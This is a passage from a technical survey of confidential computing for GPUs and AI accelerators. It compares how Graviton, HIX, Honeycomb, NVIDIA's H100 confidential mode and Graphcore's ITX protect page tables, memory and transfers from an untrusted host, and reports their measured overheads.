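Volos and colleagues ran their emulation on a GTX Titan Black, a card with 2,880 cores and 6 GB of memory. Like NVIDIA's other cards, it has a command processor that outsiders cannot program. Their runtime split each command into 32-bit pieces. For each piece, it queued existing GPU commands that stored the value in a register and raised an interrupt. A handler on the host reassembled the command and carried it out by reading and writing device memory over PCIe.

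The host made every security decision in these experiments, so they measure only the overhead of the checks. The figures are probably too high, because a real command processor would read the table from nearby memory instead of across a bus.

These are the times per command in microseconds. The totals include up to 8 microseconds of work that an unprotected GPU also does.

| Command | Ownership checks | Clearing tables | Cryptography | Interrupts | Total |
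|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `CH_CREATE` | 13 | 2,246 | 11 | 58 | 2,330 |
| `CH_DESTROY` | 10,592 | – | 23 | 68 | 10,684 |
| `CH_PDE`, table for 4 KB pages | 104 | 3,783 | – | 62 | 3,950 |
| `CH_PDE`, table for 128 KB pages | 62 | 57 | – | 63 | 183 |
| `CH_PTE`, eight 4 KB pages | 14 | – | 21 | 82 | 125 |
| `CH_PTE`, eight 128 KB pages | 297 | – | 21 | 78 | 404 |

For the most frequent command, `CH_PTE` on small pages, the ownership checks took 14 of 125 microseconds, while the interrupts, which exist only in the emulation, took 82. Big pages take longer because each one covers 32 ownership records, so eight of them require 256 lookups.

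The checks took between 1.2 and 1.8 microseconds per record on the emulator. A language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights fills about 3.9 million records, so checking them all at that speed would take roughly 4.5 to 7 seconds. The server would run these checks once, when it loads the model, and real hardware should be much faster.

Encryption added far more overhead than ownership did. Copying 64 MB to the GPU took 11 milliseconds without protection and 177 with it. Hashing on the CPU and decrypting on the GPU made up almost 80% of the protected time, because the CPU had no instructions for the hash function (SHA-3) and the GPU had none for the cipher (AES). At start-up, creating a context took 253 milliseconds instead of 78, mostly because it included generating the user's key pair, and loading a program took 85 instead of under 2.

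Volos and colleagues then ran three complete programs. The total overhead was 17% for a small image classifier trained on the Cifar-10 dataset, 26% for an option-pricing program and 33% for a network trained on handwritten digits. They observed that overhead falls as the ratio of computation to data transfer rises. The digit network does less arithmetic per batch than the classifier, so it spends a larger share of its time on encrypted copying. The option-pricing program runs one long GPU program per batch, and its isolation overhead comes mainly from setting up the context.

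The 17% figure assumes a decryption engine in the GPU's command processor, which the researchers did not have. In the emulation without one, the classifier ran 53% slower in training and 57% slower in testing. It launches many short GPU programs, and the emulator had to decrypt the commands for each launch in software. Authenticating commands caused 77% of the training overhead and 66% of the testing overhead. To estimate the engine's effect, the researchers sent the commands to the GPU in plaintext and added a delay based on published figures for such an engine. Decryption time fell from 3 microseconds per launch to about 0.03, and the overhead from isolation fell from 35–41% to 5–7%.

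That drop is too large to come from removing the decryption time alone. Each protected launch added 9.2 microseconds, of which Volos and colleagues attribute 0.8 to encryption and 3.0 to decryption. Removing the 3.0 microseconds would cut the overhead by a third, but they estimate a cut of more than four fifths. Most of the unexplained 5.4 microseconds presumably came from the emulator as well. The estimate is plausible, but only a hardware implementation could confirm it.

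### Fragmentation

Graviton's driver cannot move a protected page. On an ordinary GPU, the driver reduces fragmentation by copying buffers closer together to form larger free blocks. Under Graviton, the driver is not allowed to copy protected data or remap it, so the protected region may have plenty of free memory but only in pieces too small for big pages. Volos and colleagues left hardware support for compaction to future work.

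Graviton has this problem because it doesn't trust the driver, and NVIDIA's H100 avoids it by trusting the driver inside the CVM. Gu and colleagues believe that the H100's copy engines can also move plaintext from one part of the CPR to another, which compaction requires.

### Paging on demand

Volos and colleagues also left out on-demand paging, which lets a program use more memory than the GPU has. With on-demand paging, a page stays in CPU memory until the GPU touches it and raises a fault. The driver then brings the page in, moving another out if necessary. This would be awkward under Graviton's rules because the user would have to supply a MAC for every page that leaves, and every page that arrives would have to be decrypted before the waiting program could continue.

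The H100 supports on-demand paging in confidential mode, again with the driver inside the CVM. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026) traced the driver on real hardware and found that it encrypts every 4 KB page in software on a single thread, at about 1.3 GB per second. In one neural network workload, encryption took more than 70% of the time the CPU spent handling faults.

The driver also cannot easily encrypt pages in advance. The cipher needs a number, called an initialization vector, that must never repeat under the same key. NVIDIA's design takes this number from a counter that the CPU and GPU advance together with each transfer, so a page's number depends on when the page moves. The driver therefore waits for the fault before encrypting, even though its thread is idle for 87% of the run on average.

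Yang and Jog propose storing a separate number for each 2 MB block, with one copy in GPU memory and another in protected CPU memory. The driver could then encrypt pages in any order and, while idle, prepare the ones the GPU is likely to need next. In simulation, programs ran 2.22 times as fast on average as under the existing confidential mode, and 2.74 times as fast when the driver also fetched neighbouring pages aggressively. The numbers would take 8 MB in each of the GPU's memory stacks. The scheme relies on the assumption, which Yang and Jog trace back to Graviton, that an attacker cannot tamper with memory inside the GPU package.

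The proposal makes paging faster for a trusted driver. It does not show how an untrusted driver could page protected memory, so this remains a limitation of Graviton's design.

### More than one GPU

Graviton covers a single GPU, but large models run on many. The page table entries described earlier can point to memory on another GPU, but each Graviton command processor tracks only its own GPU's pages. To approve a mapping to a page on a second GPU, the first GPU's command processor would have to query the second's over a link that the host might control.

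In *Supporting Secure Multi-GPU Computing with Dynamic and Batched Metadata Management*, Na, Kim and colleagues (2024) designed lower-overhead ways to protect traffic on the link between GPUs that read small pieces of one another's memory directly instead of moving whole pages. They noted that existing designs had no protection optimized for such systems.

Commercial hardware now protects this traffic too. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), confidential mode encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs. Encryption keeps an eavesdropper from reading data in transit, but it does not control which context may map a page on the GPU at the other end. If a single CVM controls all the GPUs, its driver can make that decision. If the GPUs serve users with different keys under an untrusted driver, they would need to coordinate their ownership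 tables, and neither of these works describes how.

### The cost of changing the hardware

Only a chip's manufacturer can build Graviton. Wang and Oswald note that hardware changes take a long time to reach production and that several later research projects looked for software methods instead. Volos and colleagues hoped to extend the approach to other accelerators. A Microsoft patent filing by Volos and Vaswani describes the ownership table and the command processor's checks for a "peripheral device package", a term broad enough to include other accelerators.

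Most later designs also move the driver out of the untrusted operating system. Of the eleven designs in Wang and Oswald's comparison, Graviton is the only one for x86 processors that leaves it there. Two designs for Arm chips, where the GPU shares the CPU's memory, do something similar. The H100 and several others move all or part of the driver into a protected environment on the CPU. This allows compaction and paging without new commands, but a flaw in the driver can then expose the user's data. In Graviton, the same flaw could at worst stop the user's program, if the command processor does its checks correctly.

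## Giving control of the page tables to trusted software

The alternative to Graviton's new hardware is to let software keep writing the page tables but move that software out of the host's control. The design must also prevent the host from interfering with the route between that software and the GPU.

### HIX: the driver in an enclave

Jang, Tang and colleagues designed HIX to protect GPUs without modifying them (*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*, 2019). HIX builds on Intel SGX, which lets a program keep code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that the operating system cannot read or alter. The parts of the driver that control the GPU move into one enclave, and each customer's program sends requests to it from a separate enclave. The operating system keeps only minor jobs, such as assigning virtual addresses.

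SGX alone would not protect the driver's access to the GPU. The driver reaches the GPU through MMIO addresses, and the operating system controls the CPU page tables that map them. A hostile operating system could map those addresses into its own program and edit the GPU's page tables directly. It could also redirect the driver's addresses to ordinary memory, where the host could read commands meant for the GPU.

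HIX therefore applies an ownership check to the CPU's translations. When the driver's enclave starts, the CPU records which GPU it owns and which virtual address should lead to each of the GPU's MMIO pages. Whenever the CPU looks up a translation to one of those pages, it checks three things before using the result:

- The running program is the enclave that owns the GPU.
- The virtual address is the one the enclave requested and registered.
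- The physical address matches the registered one.

The host could still tamper with the route between the CPU and the GPU. Registers in the PCIe root complex, which connects the CPU to the bus, and in any switches along the way determine which device receives each address range. HIX freezes these registers when it creates the driver's enclave. From then on, the root complex discards any request that would move the GPU's BARs or change the routing. This also prevents software from finding the size of a BAR in the normal way, by writing all ones to it, so Jang and colleagues suggest an exception for that case.

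Before accepting work, the enclave checks the GPU's BIOS and resets the GPU, which removes any program the host planted earlier. If the operating system kills the enclave, the GPU stays assigned to it, and no other software can use the GPU until a cold boot clears its memory.

Jang and colleagues emulated the new CPU and bus features and connected the emulator to a real GPU, an NVIDIA GTX 580 with 1.5 GB of memory. Programs from the Rodinia benchmark suite ran 26.8% slower on average. The slowdown depended mainly on how much data moved, because HIX encrypts transfers and the GPU had to decrypt them in software. A path-finding program that sent 256 MB to the GPU took 154% longer. Multiplying two large matrices took only 6.3% longer than without HIX, while adding two of the same size took more than twice as long as it did without HIX. A few programs with little data finished sooner under HIX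 because HIX started up faster.

These figures suggest that running the driver in an enclave adds little overhead compared with encryption. They do not measure how quickly a real CPU would perform the new checks, since the emulator ran them in software.

HIX leaves commands on the PCIe bus unencrypted. An attacker who attached hardware to the bus could inject commands that bypass the CPU's checks, but Jang and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model. HIX also lacks on-demand paging and direct transfers between GPUs, so it does not support the way servers split large models across several GPUs.

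### Honeycomb: checking programs before they run

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) leaves the driver untrusted. It checks each GPU program before execution and places two small monitors between the untrusted software and the GPU. The system runs on an AMD Radeon RX 6900 XT and lets customers who do not trust each other share the card.

Honeycomb's validator uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it. It reads the compiled binary, so a malicious compiler cannot hide anything from it. The validator divides the program's virtual address space into regions with different rules. The program may write freely in its private region, but its code and arguments are in a read-only region. It cannot access the protected region, which holds Honeycomb's own data. Another region stores values that do not fit in the GPU's registers.

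If a program passes, the analysis has established that:

- Every memory access stays within a region where the rules allow it, in every possible run that meets the stated conditions.
- The program never reads a register before writing to it, so it cannot pick up a value left by another program.
- Every jump leads to a valid instruction. The validator rejects jumps whose target the program computes while running, as well as code that modifies itself.

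### One proof

Mai and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that fills a buffer with a fixed value. It runs 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one 4-byte number. The address that a thread writes to is:

address = base + 4 × (256 × block number + thread number)

Block numbers run from 0 to 127 and thread numbers from 0 to 255. The last thread's write therefore starts 131,068 bytes into the buffer and ends at 131,072 bytes. As long as the buffer starts at least 131,072 bytes below the top of the private region, no thread can write past the top. The private region begins at address zero, so there is nothing below it to protect.

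The validator cannot determine where the buffer will start, because the program receives that address as an argument. The developer therefore supplies a condition on the argument, called a precondition. The validator uses it to complete the proof, and a monitor checks the actual argument against it at every launch.

The method works well when addresses follow a regular pattern, as they do in matrix multiplication. It fails when a program reads an index from memory and uses it to find another value, because the index could be anything. The developer then has to add a bounds check that runs with the program.

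Neural networks needed few such checks. Mai and colleagues validated the GPU programs for BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, without adding any checks to the programs' 1,768 memory instructions. Training a GPT-2 model with the NanoGPT code involved 7,202 memory instructions and required 44 added checks, which went into sorting routines that took less than 0.02% of the running time. Validating the NanoGPT programs took a total of 162 milliseconds and was done once, when they loaded.

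The developer has more work to do than these numbers indicate. NanoGPT needed 1,529 preconditions, which the researchers generated with a script. They had more trouble getting PyTorch, the framework that runs the model, to use the validated programs, and eventually modified the software that loads those programs.

### The monitors behind the proof

The proof covers only virtual addresses. If the driver mapped another customer's physical page into a program's private region, a validated program could read that page without breaking any rule. Honeycomb therefore also has to control the mappings.

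One design runs the GPU driver in a separate virtual machine with its own copy of Linux. A monitor beneath that virtual machine intercepts everything the driver sends to the GPU. AMD's driver keeps the page tables in device memory and edits them over MMIO, so every edit passes through the monitor. The monitor records who owns each page, as Graviton's command processor does, and stops the driver from giving the same private page to two customers. It also prevents programs from mapping the page tables.

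The other monitor runs inside each customer's CVM, at a higher privilege level than the CVM's operating system. It lets only validated programs launch, and it manages the encrypted transfers to and from the GPU.

The driver's monitor also has to recognize a safe start-up sequence, but Mai and colleagues found no public specification for this GPU. They instead modeled the permitted steps from the driver's source code and a recording of the driver starting the GPU normally. They also found five bugs in AMD's driver that violated security, all of which the Linux developers have fixed. The model is based on what the driver does, so an undocumented GPU feature that the driver doesn't use could still provide a route to memory.

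### What the Honeycomb prototype tested

BERT ran about 2% slower under Honeycomb, and NanoGPT training did not slow down. Across all 23 test programs, running time ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than with AMD's software. Honeycomb replaces part of that software with a simpler version that is often faster, so these comparisons may understate how much the security checks slow programs down.

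Some operations became much slower. Launching an empty GPU program took 25 microseconds instead of 13, and copying data to the GPU and back peaked at 2.2 GB per second instead of 10.6. These slowdowns matter little for programs that spend most of their time computing.

Because every program on the GPU has passed validation, two customers' programs can also exchange plaintext through device memory. A trusted routine copies the data into a buffer that the receiver can read but not change. This method was up to 529 times as fast as sending the data through an encrypted buffer on the host.

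The prototype did not provide the full protection intended in the design. Mai and colleagues had not enabled SEV-SNP for the virtual machine containing the driver and its monitor, because they had difficulty passing the GPU into it. A hostile host could therefore have altered the monitor on the test machine. The design also assumes that device memory is inside the GPU's package, but the RX 6900 XT has separate memory chips on its circuit board. Honeycomb also needs either a protected connection to the GPU or a server that detects physical tampering.

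### NVIDIA: the driver inside the customer's CVM

In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the host assigns a whole GPU to a CVM, where the customer runs a private copy of NVIDIA's drivers. Gu and colleagues tested this with an H100 and an AMD server using SEV-SNP. Two drivers in the CVM matter for memory. The kernel-mode driver sets up the GPU, and the unified virtual memory (UVM) driver gives the CPU and GPU a common address space and moves pages between them.

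The kernel-mode driver works with the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the GPU that handles initialization and resource management. The driver supplies the GSP's firmware in memory that the host can alter. Another processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on a small loader, then starts the loader. The loader copies the main firmware into device memory and verifies it before it runs. As a result, neither the host nor a compromised driver can install firmware that NVIDIA has not signed.

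The driver controls the GSP through encrypted requests. Gu and colleagues extracted definitions of 1,588 request types from NVIDIA's development kit. A flaw in how the firmware handles any of them could matter if an attacker takes over the driver.

Some important parts of the arrangement remain closed to outsiders:

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the entries for unified memory? | The UVM driver, through a copy engine | Gu and colleagues traced the open-source driver |
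| Where do the page tables reside? | Almost certainly in the CPR | Inference from the restrictions on access |
| Does GSP firmware also write page tables? | Unknown | The firmware is closed-source |
| How does CUDA submit GPU programs in this mode? | Partly known | CUDA's runtime and user-mode driver are closed-source |

Gu and colleagues do not state where the page tables reside, but the tables are presumably in protected device memory. The host can write to unprotected device memory and to shared host memory, so it could edit tables stored in either place. Encrypting the commands that write page table entries would not prevent this.

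Gu and colleagues also recorded 4,394 direct transfers between the kernel-mode driver and the GSP during one CVM's lifetime. These transfers replace the access the driver normally has through BAR2. About 90% were writes, and their sizes ranged from 8 bytes, the length of one page table entry, to 4,096 bytes, a full page of them. The sizes are consistent with page table updates, but also with updates to other control structures.

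### One allocation

On an unprotected GPU, the UVM driver adds its commands directly to a copy engine's queue. In confidential mode, that queue is in the CPR, where the driver cannot reach it even though it is trusted, so the driver needs another way to start work.

NVIDIA solves this with 16 launch channels that the driver sets up in advance. SEC2, the security microcontroller that also clears freed memory, accepts signed set-up commands from shared memory and installs the channels' permanent commands in the CPR. According to DragonFly BSD's *uvm conf computing*, a copy of a header file from NVIDIA's driver, the UVM driver's largest request to SEC2 is a decryption, which needs at most 10 of the 64 entries allowed in a signed command list.

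Suppose that a program in the CVM needs a new page of GPU memory for weights, and that the UVM driver manages it:

1. The driver chooses a free physical page and prepares commands that will write its page table entry.
2. It encrypts these commands and puts them in shared memory, along with a second encrypted batch that will launch them.
3. A launch channel runs its permanent command, which decrypts the launch batch into the CPR.
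4. The launch batch decrypts the driver's commands, places them in another copy engine's queue and starts that engine.
5. The copy engine writes the page table entry.
6. The GPU places an encrypted completion signal in shared memory, which the driver checks before it continues.

A partner channel then moves the launch channel back to its permanent command, ready for the next request.

The host carries these messages but cannot read the addresses in them or change them undetected. It can delay or drop a request, which leaves the page unmapped. The queue to SEC2 is less protected, because its contents and position are in plaintext. Gu and colleagues point out that the host might redirect SEC2 to different commands. SEC2 would still check their signature, so the host could not insert its own commands.

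This system has no equivalent of Graviton's owner check or its signed permission to unmap a page. The customer's driver decides which program owns a page and when to unmap it. If a bug causes the driver to map one program's page into another program in the same CVM, nothing in the published design would stop it.

### Page faults

A page fault occurs when a GPU program uses an address that has no valid mapping. With unified memory this is normal, since the page may be in the CVM's memory. The GPU pauses the affected threads, the driver moves the page, and the threads retry the access.

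Outside confidential mode, the UVM driver reads these faults directly from a buffer that it shares with the GPU. Confidential mode moves that buffer into the CPR and gives control of it to the GSP. The UVM driver instead has two buffers in shared memory. One receives retryable faults from the GPU's compute units, and the other receives faults from engines such as the copy engines. The GSP encrypts each fault record with a key for that type of fault, copies it to the right buffer and notifies the driver. The driver then checks the record for tampering and decrypts it.

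### One page migration

DragonFly BSD hosts a copy of an older version of NVIDIA's UVM driver, whose code shows how a page moves in confidential mode. Combined with the tracing by Gu and colleagues, it gives this sequence for a page that a GPU program needs but that is still in the CVM:

| Step | What happens | What the host can observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A GPU thread uses the address, and the GPU records a fault in the CPR | The fault buffer's position changes |
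| 2 | The GSP sends the driver an encrypted fault record | Ciphertext and its timing |
| 3 | The driver waits for earlier work on that block of memory, then encrypts the 4 KB page into a staging buffer | Ciphertext |
| 4 | A copy engine checks the data's authentication tag and decrypts the page into the CPR | A read of the staging buffer |
| 5 | The driver has a copy engine write the page table entry, and the thread retries its access | More encrypted commands |

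According to a comment in the code, these transfers do not depend on any GPU mapping of the CVM's pages. The GPU needs access only to the staging buffer, so a wrong entry in the GPU's page table cannot by itself expose the CVM's private memory.

When the GPU runs short of memory, pages move from the GPU back to the CVM. A copy engine encrypts each page into the staging buffer, and the driver decrypts it into the CVM once the copy engine finishes. If the authentication tag is wrong, the driver treats this as a fatal error. A host could therefore stop the customer's work by changing one byte in the staging buffer, but the altered page would not reach the program.

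Applications do not have to manage any of this. An NVIDIA representative explains in the forum thread *UVM in confidential computing mode* that prefetching pages and using more memory than the GPU has still work. However, programs that pin buffers in host memory for the GPU to use directly can run into problems.

### Comparing the designs

| | HIX | Honeycomb | NVIDIA's confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
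| Who writes the page tables | A driver in an enclave | An untrusted driver under a monitor | A driver in the customer's CVM |
| Trusted software | The driver's enclave, the user's enclave and the GPU's BIOS | Two monitors, the validator and a runtime, more than 82,000 lines in total | The CVM's operating system and drivers, plus GPU firmware |
| Hardware changes | New CPU instructions and checks, and a modified PCIe root complex | None of its own, but it needs a CPU with CVMs and a trusted connection to the GPU | Memory and register filters, and engines that encrypt or verify data |
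| Reported slowdown | 26.8% on average for Rodinia | About 2% for BERT and none for NanoGPT | Little for compute-heavy work, according to NVIDIA |
| What a compromised driver gives an attacker | Control of the GPU and the data of everyone using it | The power to stop programs, but no data if the monitors work | The data that the CVM has on its GPU |

The slowdowns are not comparable, because the researchers used different GPUs, workloads and baselines. HIX in particular ran on a card without encryption hardware.

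The amounts of trusted code are also hard to compare. Honeycomb's 82,000 lines replace about 1.5 million lines of Linux and AMD's driver, plus nearly 400,000 lines of AMD's other GPU software. Far less code can contain a mistake, but a single flaw in the validator could let one customer's program reach another's data. Wang and Oswald call it unreasonable to judge two protected environments by size alone. Outsiders cannot count the lines of trusted code in NVIDIA's design because the GPU's firmware is closed.

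The two designs differ more clearly in what a compromised driver exposes. HIX has one driver enclave for all users of a GPU, so an attacker who controls the enclave can read everyone's data. NVIDIA's design limits the damage to one CVM, and an attacker with full control of that CVM would already have the prompts and weights before they reached the GPU. But if a company serves many customers from one CVM, the attacker gets all their data.

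NVIDIA's approach also depends on the CVM keeping the host out, but Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found security flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX.

### A host without administrators

A cloud company can also leave the hypervisor in control of the page tables but remove the ways its staff could use that control. Such a host runs only the software needed to start virtual machines and connect their devices. It has no general-purpose operating system for an administrator to log in to and no command for reading a customer's memory.

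Amazon Web Services says its Nitro System uses separate cards to handle storage, networking and management, and a reduced hypervisor to divide up the CPU and memory. It also says that nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine, and that its staff maintain the hosts through a limited set of logged commands.

Giving trusted software control of the page tables protects against a dishonest employee or someone who steals an administrator's password. It works with ordinary accelerators and avoids encrypted staging buffers, because the hypervisor can give a virtual machine direct access to its GPU.

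The customer has to trust the company, though. The hypervisor still controls the CPU's page tables and can reach the GPU's memory, so a flaw in it could expose the weights. The company could also install a different hypervisor, by choice or under a government order. The CPU would still protect a CVM's memory from a malicious replacement, but if the company uses a minimal host alone, the replacement could read everything. The customer would then rely on the company's procedures and any outside audits to prevent this.

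An operator can combine the two by running CVMs and protected GPUs on hosts that no administrator can enter. An attacker would then have to get into the host before trying to exploit a flaw in the CVM.

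## Fixing the memory layout before the job starts

Graviton and the trusted drivers have to check changes to page tables because GPU programs keep allocating and freeing memory while they run. A compiler can remove most of that work by deciding in advance where every weight, activation and instruction will go. No driver then has to place them at run time, and the host has few mappings left to change.

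*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip that works this way. IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX) protect jobs on Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), an AI accelerator, even if the cloud company controls all the software on the server and taps the PCIe bus. ITX can run without a trusted CPU, so the server's processor needs no security features of its own.

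### Memory inside the chip

The GC200, the IPU that Vaswani and colleagues used, has 1,472 small processors called tiles. Each tile has about 600 KB of SRAM, a fast on-chip memory, for a total of roughly 900 MB. A tile reads its own SRAM with a fixed delay and no cache, and exchanges data with other tiles over connections inside the chip.

The compiler splits each layer of the network among the tiles, assigns memory to every piece and schedules the computation. The finished program contains every transfer the job will make, including those to and from the host. On an unprotected GPU, the host could insert a forged copy command into the queue while a job runs. The IPU's tiles have no such queue because they run only the program loaded at the start. Vaswani and colleagues contrast this with GuardNN, an earlier design without a trusted CPU that encrypted the data but let the host change the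 order of the instructions.

The IPU does have page tables, but they translate only the tiles' requests for host memory. The tiles read training data from a ring buffer in host memory, which the host's runtime refills during the job, and the page tables direct those reads to the buffer. The host can therefore still make a read return the wrong block, and the encryption has to detect this.

### Shutting the host out

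Normally, the host can read and write the tiles' memory through a BAR. ITX adds a security chip to the board, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), which takes that access away before a job starts:

1. The CCU waits until no reads or writes between the host and the IPU are in progress.
2. It switches the IPU into trusted mode by writing to a configuration register. From then on, only the CCU and the board's control microcontroller can reach the configuration registers and the tiles' memory.
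3. It clears the memory of every tile.
4. It measures the configuration registers and includes the result in a signed report for the users.

The clearing comes after the switch, so the host has no chance to plant anything in the cleared memory.

Only a reset of the chip ends trusted mode. The IPU's ordinary resets left the tiles' memory intact, so the engineers extended them to erase the memory and the encryption keys. If the host forces a reset of the whole board, the control microcontroller clears the memory before it restores the PCIe connection, the same order as on the H100.

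This design satisfies the four conditions with very few mechanisms. One job has the entire IPU, so the host has no second context to map a page into. Nothing unmaps the job's memory while the job runs, trusted mode blocks the BAR, and the device clears everything before the next job.

### A training job with three parties

Suppose one company has written a model and two others have images to train it on. None of them trusts the others or the cloud company.

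The model's developer compiles the training code on its own premises. The compiler produces the program for the IPU and a job manifest, a file with the program's hash and a list of the data and keys the job needs at each stage. The parties have to trust the compiler, but not the developer's copy of its output, because each party can review the source code, compile it and confirm that the result is identical. The developer then encrypts the program and the initial weights, the data providers encrypt their images and labels, and all three parties upload the ciphertext to the server.

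The host asks the CCU to prepare the IPU. The CCU carries out the four steps above and signs its report, which also covers the manifest, the identities of the parties and a fresh public key. Each party checks the report and combines the CCU's public key with its own private key to compute a shared secret. The host carries the messages but cannot work out this secret. Each party then uses the secret to encrypt its data key and a random number (a nonce), and sends both to the CCU. After that, the parties can go offline.

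Vaswani and colleagues give an example of how such a job proceeds. At each numbered point, the IPU stops to synchronize with the host:

| Point | Contents of the ring buffer | Keys the CCU loads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Keys for checkpoints and the finished model |
| 1 | The encrypted program | The developer's key |
| 2 | The first batch from both data providers | The two providers' keys |
| 3 | The second batch | – |
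| 4 | An encrypted checkpoint, written by the tiles | – |
| 5 | The final batch | – |
| 6 | The encrypted model, written by the tiles | – |

The untrusted host runtime follows the manifest and requests each key change from the CCU. If it requests a change at the wrong time, decryption fails and the job stops, but no data leaks.

The CCU derives the key to the finished model from all the parties' nonces. The parties can compute that key themselves once they have exchanged nonces, or the CCU can send it to recipients named in the report. The host handles only ciphertext.

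### Swapped and replayed blocks

Programs and data cross the bus in blocks called frames. Each frame is at most 1,024 bytes long and consists of a 16-byte initialization vector, the encrypted data and a 16-byte authentication tag. Four engines on the chip encrypt, decrypt and check frames as fast as the PCIe connection can deliver them, up to 32 GB per second.

The tag reveals any change to a frame, but it does not prevent the host from moving frames around. Suppose a tile requests frame 5 of an image stream and the host returns frame 3. The data provider encrypted frame 3 with the right key, and the engine reads the initialization vector from the frame itself, so decryption succeeds and the tag is valid. The model would then train on the wrong images. This has the same effect as a remapping attack, because an address leads to data that belongs somewhere else.

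ITX prevents this by having the compiler build each frame's initialization vector from the stream's type, the stream's number and the frame's position in the stream. The tile compares the vector expected for the frame it requested with the one it received. Here the positions differ, so the tile raises a security exception, and the CCU can then end the job and clear the chip. The check doesn't require a record of earlier frames or cooperation from the host.

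| The host's attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Change a byte in a frame | The tag is wrong |
| Swap two frames, or send an old one again | The tag is valid, but the vector is wrong |
| Send a frame from another stream | The tag is wrong if the streams have different keys; otherwise the vector is |
| Point the page tables at other host memory | The tag or the vector is wrong |
| Withhold a frame | The job stalls, and no data leaks |
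| Resume the job from an old checkpoint | ITX may accept it |

Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the last row. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, saved so that a job can resume after a failure. Its frames carry a counter that identifies the checkpoint, so the host cannot mix pieces of two checkpoints. The CCU's report also identifies the checkpoint from which the job will resume. But ITX cannot prove that this is the latest one, because it has no trusted storage that survives a reset. Parties that were offline during the first run might not know how far it got. The harm is probably small, because a checkpoint also stores the job's position in each data stream, so a job that resumed from an old one would repeat work instead of skipping data.

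Restarting a job twice from one checkpoint could also repeat an initialization vector under the same key, because both runs would number their new checkpoints identically. ITX avoids this by having the parties supply fresh nonces for each run, so each run has its own checkpoint key.

### What the tests measured

The GC200 includes experimental hardware for ITX, which takes up less than 1% of the chip. Vaswani and colleagues tested it on a development board from 2020, using one of the board's two IPUs. According to their conference slides, it ran at 900 MHz out of a possible 1,400. They trained three image classifiers on the Cifar-10 dataset and ran the same training on a 48-core AMD server, with and without SEV-SNP. The table gives images processed per second:

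| Model | CPU, unprotected | CPU with SEV-SNP | IPU, unprotected | IPU with ITX | Time added by ITX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 1,403 | 1,276 | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58% |
| ResNet-56 | 482 | 446 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 14% |
| ResNet-110 | 239 | 212 | 2,939 | 2,849 | 3% |

The paper's abstract reports less than 5% overhead and up to 17 times the performance of SEV-SNP, but these figures come from different models. Only ResNet-110 had an overhead below 5%, and it ran 13 times as fast as on the protected CPU. ResNet-56 ran 17 times as fast, with an overhead of 14%.

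The percentages vary so much because most of the added time is fixed. ITX added 34 seconds to the ResNet-110 run, which took 1,089 seconds without it. Judging by the throughput figures, it also added about 34 seconds to the ResNet-20 run, which took only 58. Nearly all of the added time went into preparing the IPU, loading keys and clearing up afterwards. If these steps took no longer for a bigger job, ITX would slow a day of training by 0.04%.

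Encryption during the run accounted for only 4% of the added time, but these tests encrypted little data. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so even at 4 bytes per colour value, the fastest run moved about 0.3 GB per second, around 1% of what the engines are designed to handle. A job that streams large amounts of data would be a better test.

The comparison with SEV-SNP mostly measures the difference between an accelerator and a CPU, because the IPU was already 12 to 20 times as fast without any protection. The result still matters to someone whose only other confidential option is a CPU, as was the case when the board was made. It does not show how ITX compares with a protected GPU such as the H100, or how it performs on a language model.

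The tests also did not cover parts of the security design. The prototype could not resume from a checkpoint, and it did not compare the decrypted program's hash with the manifest, a check meant to catch a host that substitutes another program. The CCU is a separate chip, so an attacker with access to the board could read the keys on their way to the IPU. The links between IPUs also carry plaintext. Vaswani and colleagues propose moving the CCU's functions onto the IPU and encrypting the links.

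### Which workloads fit

A fixed layout suits training because the model and batch sizes are known in advance and a job occupies the hardware for hours or weeks. It also hides some timing information from the host, which can measure how long a whole batch takes but not how long each layer takes.

Language models are hard to run with a fixed memory layout because of their size. The weights alone of a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters take 16 GB, which would fill the SRAM of 18 IPUs, and ITX does not yet protect the links between IPUs.

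The key-value cache is harder to plan for because it grows with every token the model reads or writes. It stores intermediate results for each token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Llama 3 8B stores 128 KB per token, so 900 MB would hold fewer than 7,000 tokens, with no room left for weights. Since nobody knows in advance how long a conversation will be, a compiler that fixes the layout has to reserve space for the longest one it allows, for every user served at once. GPU software usually allocates memory in small blocks as answers grow, which wastes less but brings back the changing mappings that a fixed layout was supposed to remove.

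With enough on-chip memory, newer hardware may avoid much of this problem. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 inference chips, has 128 GB of SRAM in total. NVIDIA says its compiler schedules computation and data transfers to the exact clock cycle before a job begins. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, running on LPX with 100,000 tokens of input. For larger models, NVIDIA also offers a setup that keeps the key-value cache on GPUs and runs the layers that don't need the cache on LPX.

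Serving many users is a separate problem for ITX because each encryption engine holds only 16 keys at a time. Vaswani and colleagues suggest giving each client its own key if there are few clients and they rarely change. For a large public service, they propose a small trusted program, running in a TEE on a CPU, that receives users' requests and re-encrypts them in batches under fewer keys. A chatbot on ITX would therefore probably have to trust a CPU after all, though the trusted code would be much smaller than a full driver and operating system.

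### What became of ITX

ITX does not appear to have reached customers. In 2023, Vaswani and colleagues wrote that turning it into a product would still take significant work. Graphcore was also in financial trouble. Peddie, in *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank*, reports that the company earned $2.7 million in 2022 and lost $205 million. The Japanese company SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024 and put Graphcore's engineers to work on a new chip called Izanagi. Harold (2026), in *Europe's AI chip moment*, describes renewed investment in Graphcore, but Peddie's account of Izanagi does not mention confidential computing.

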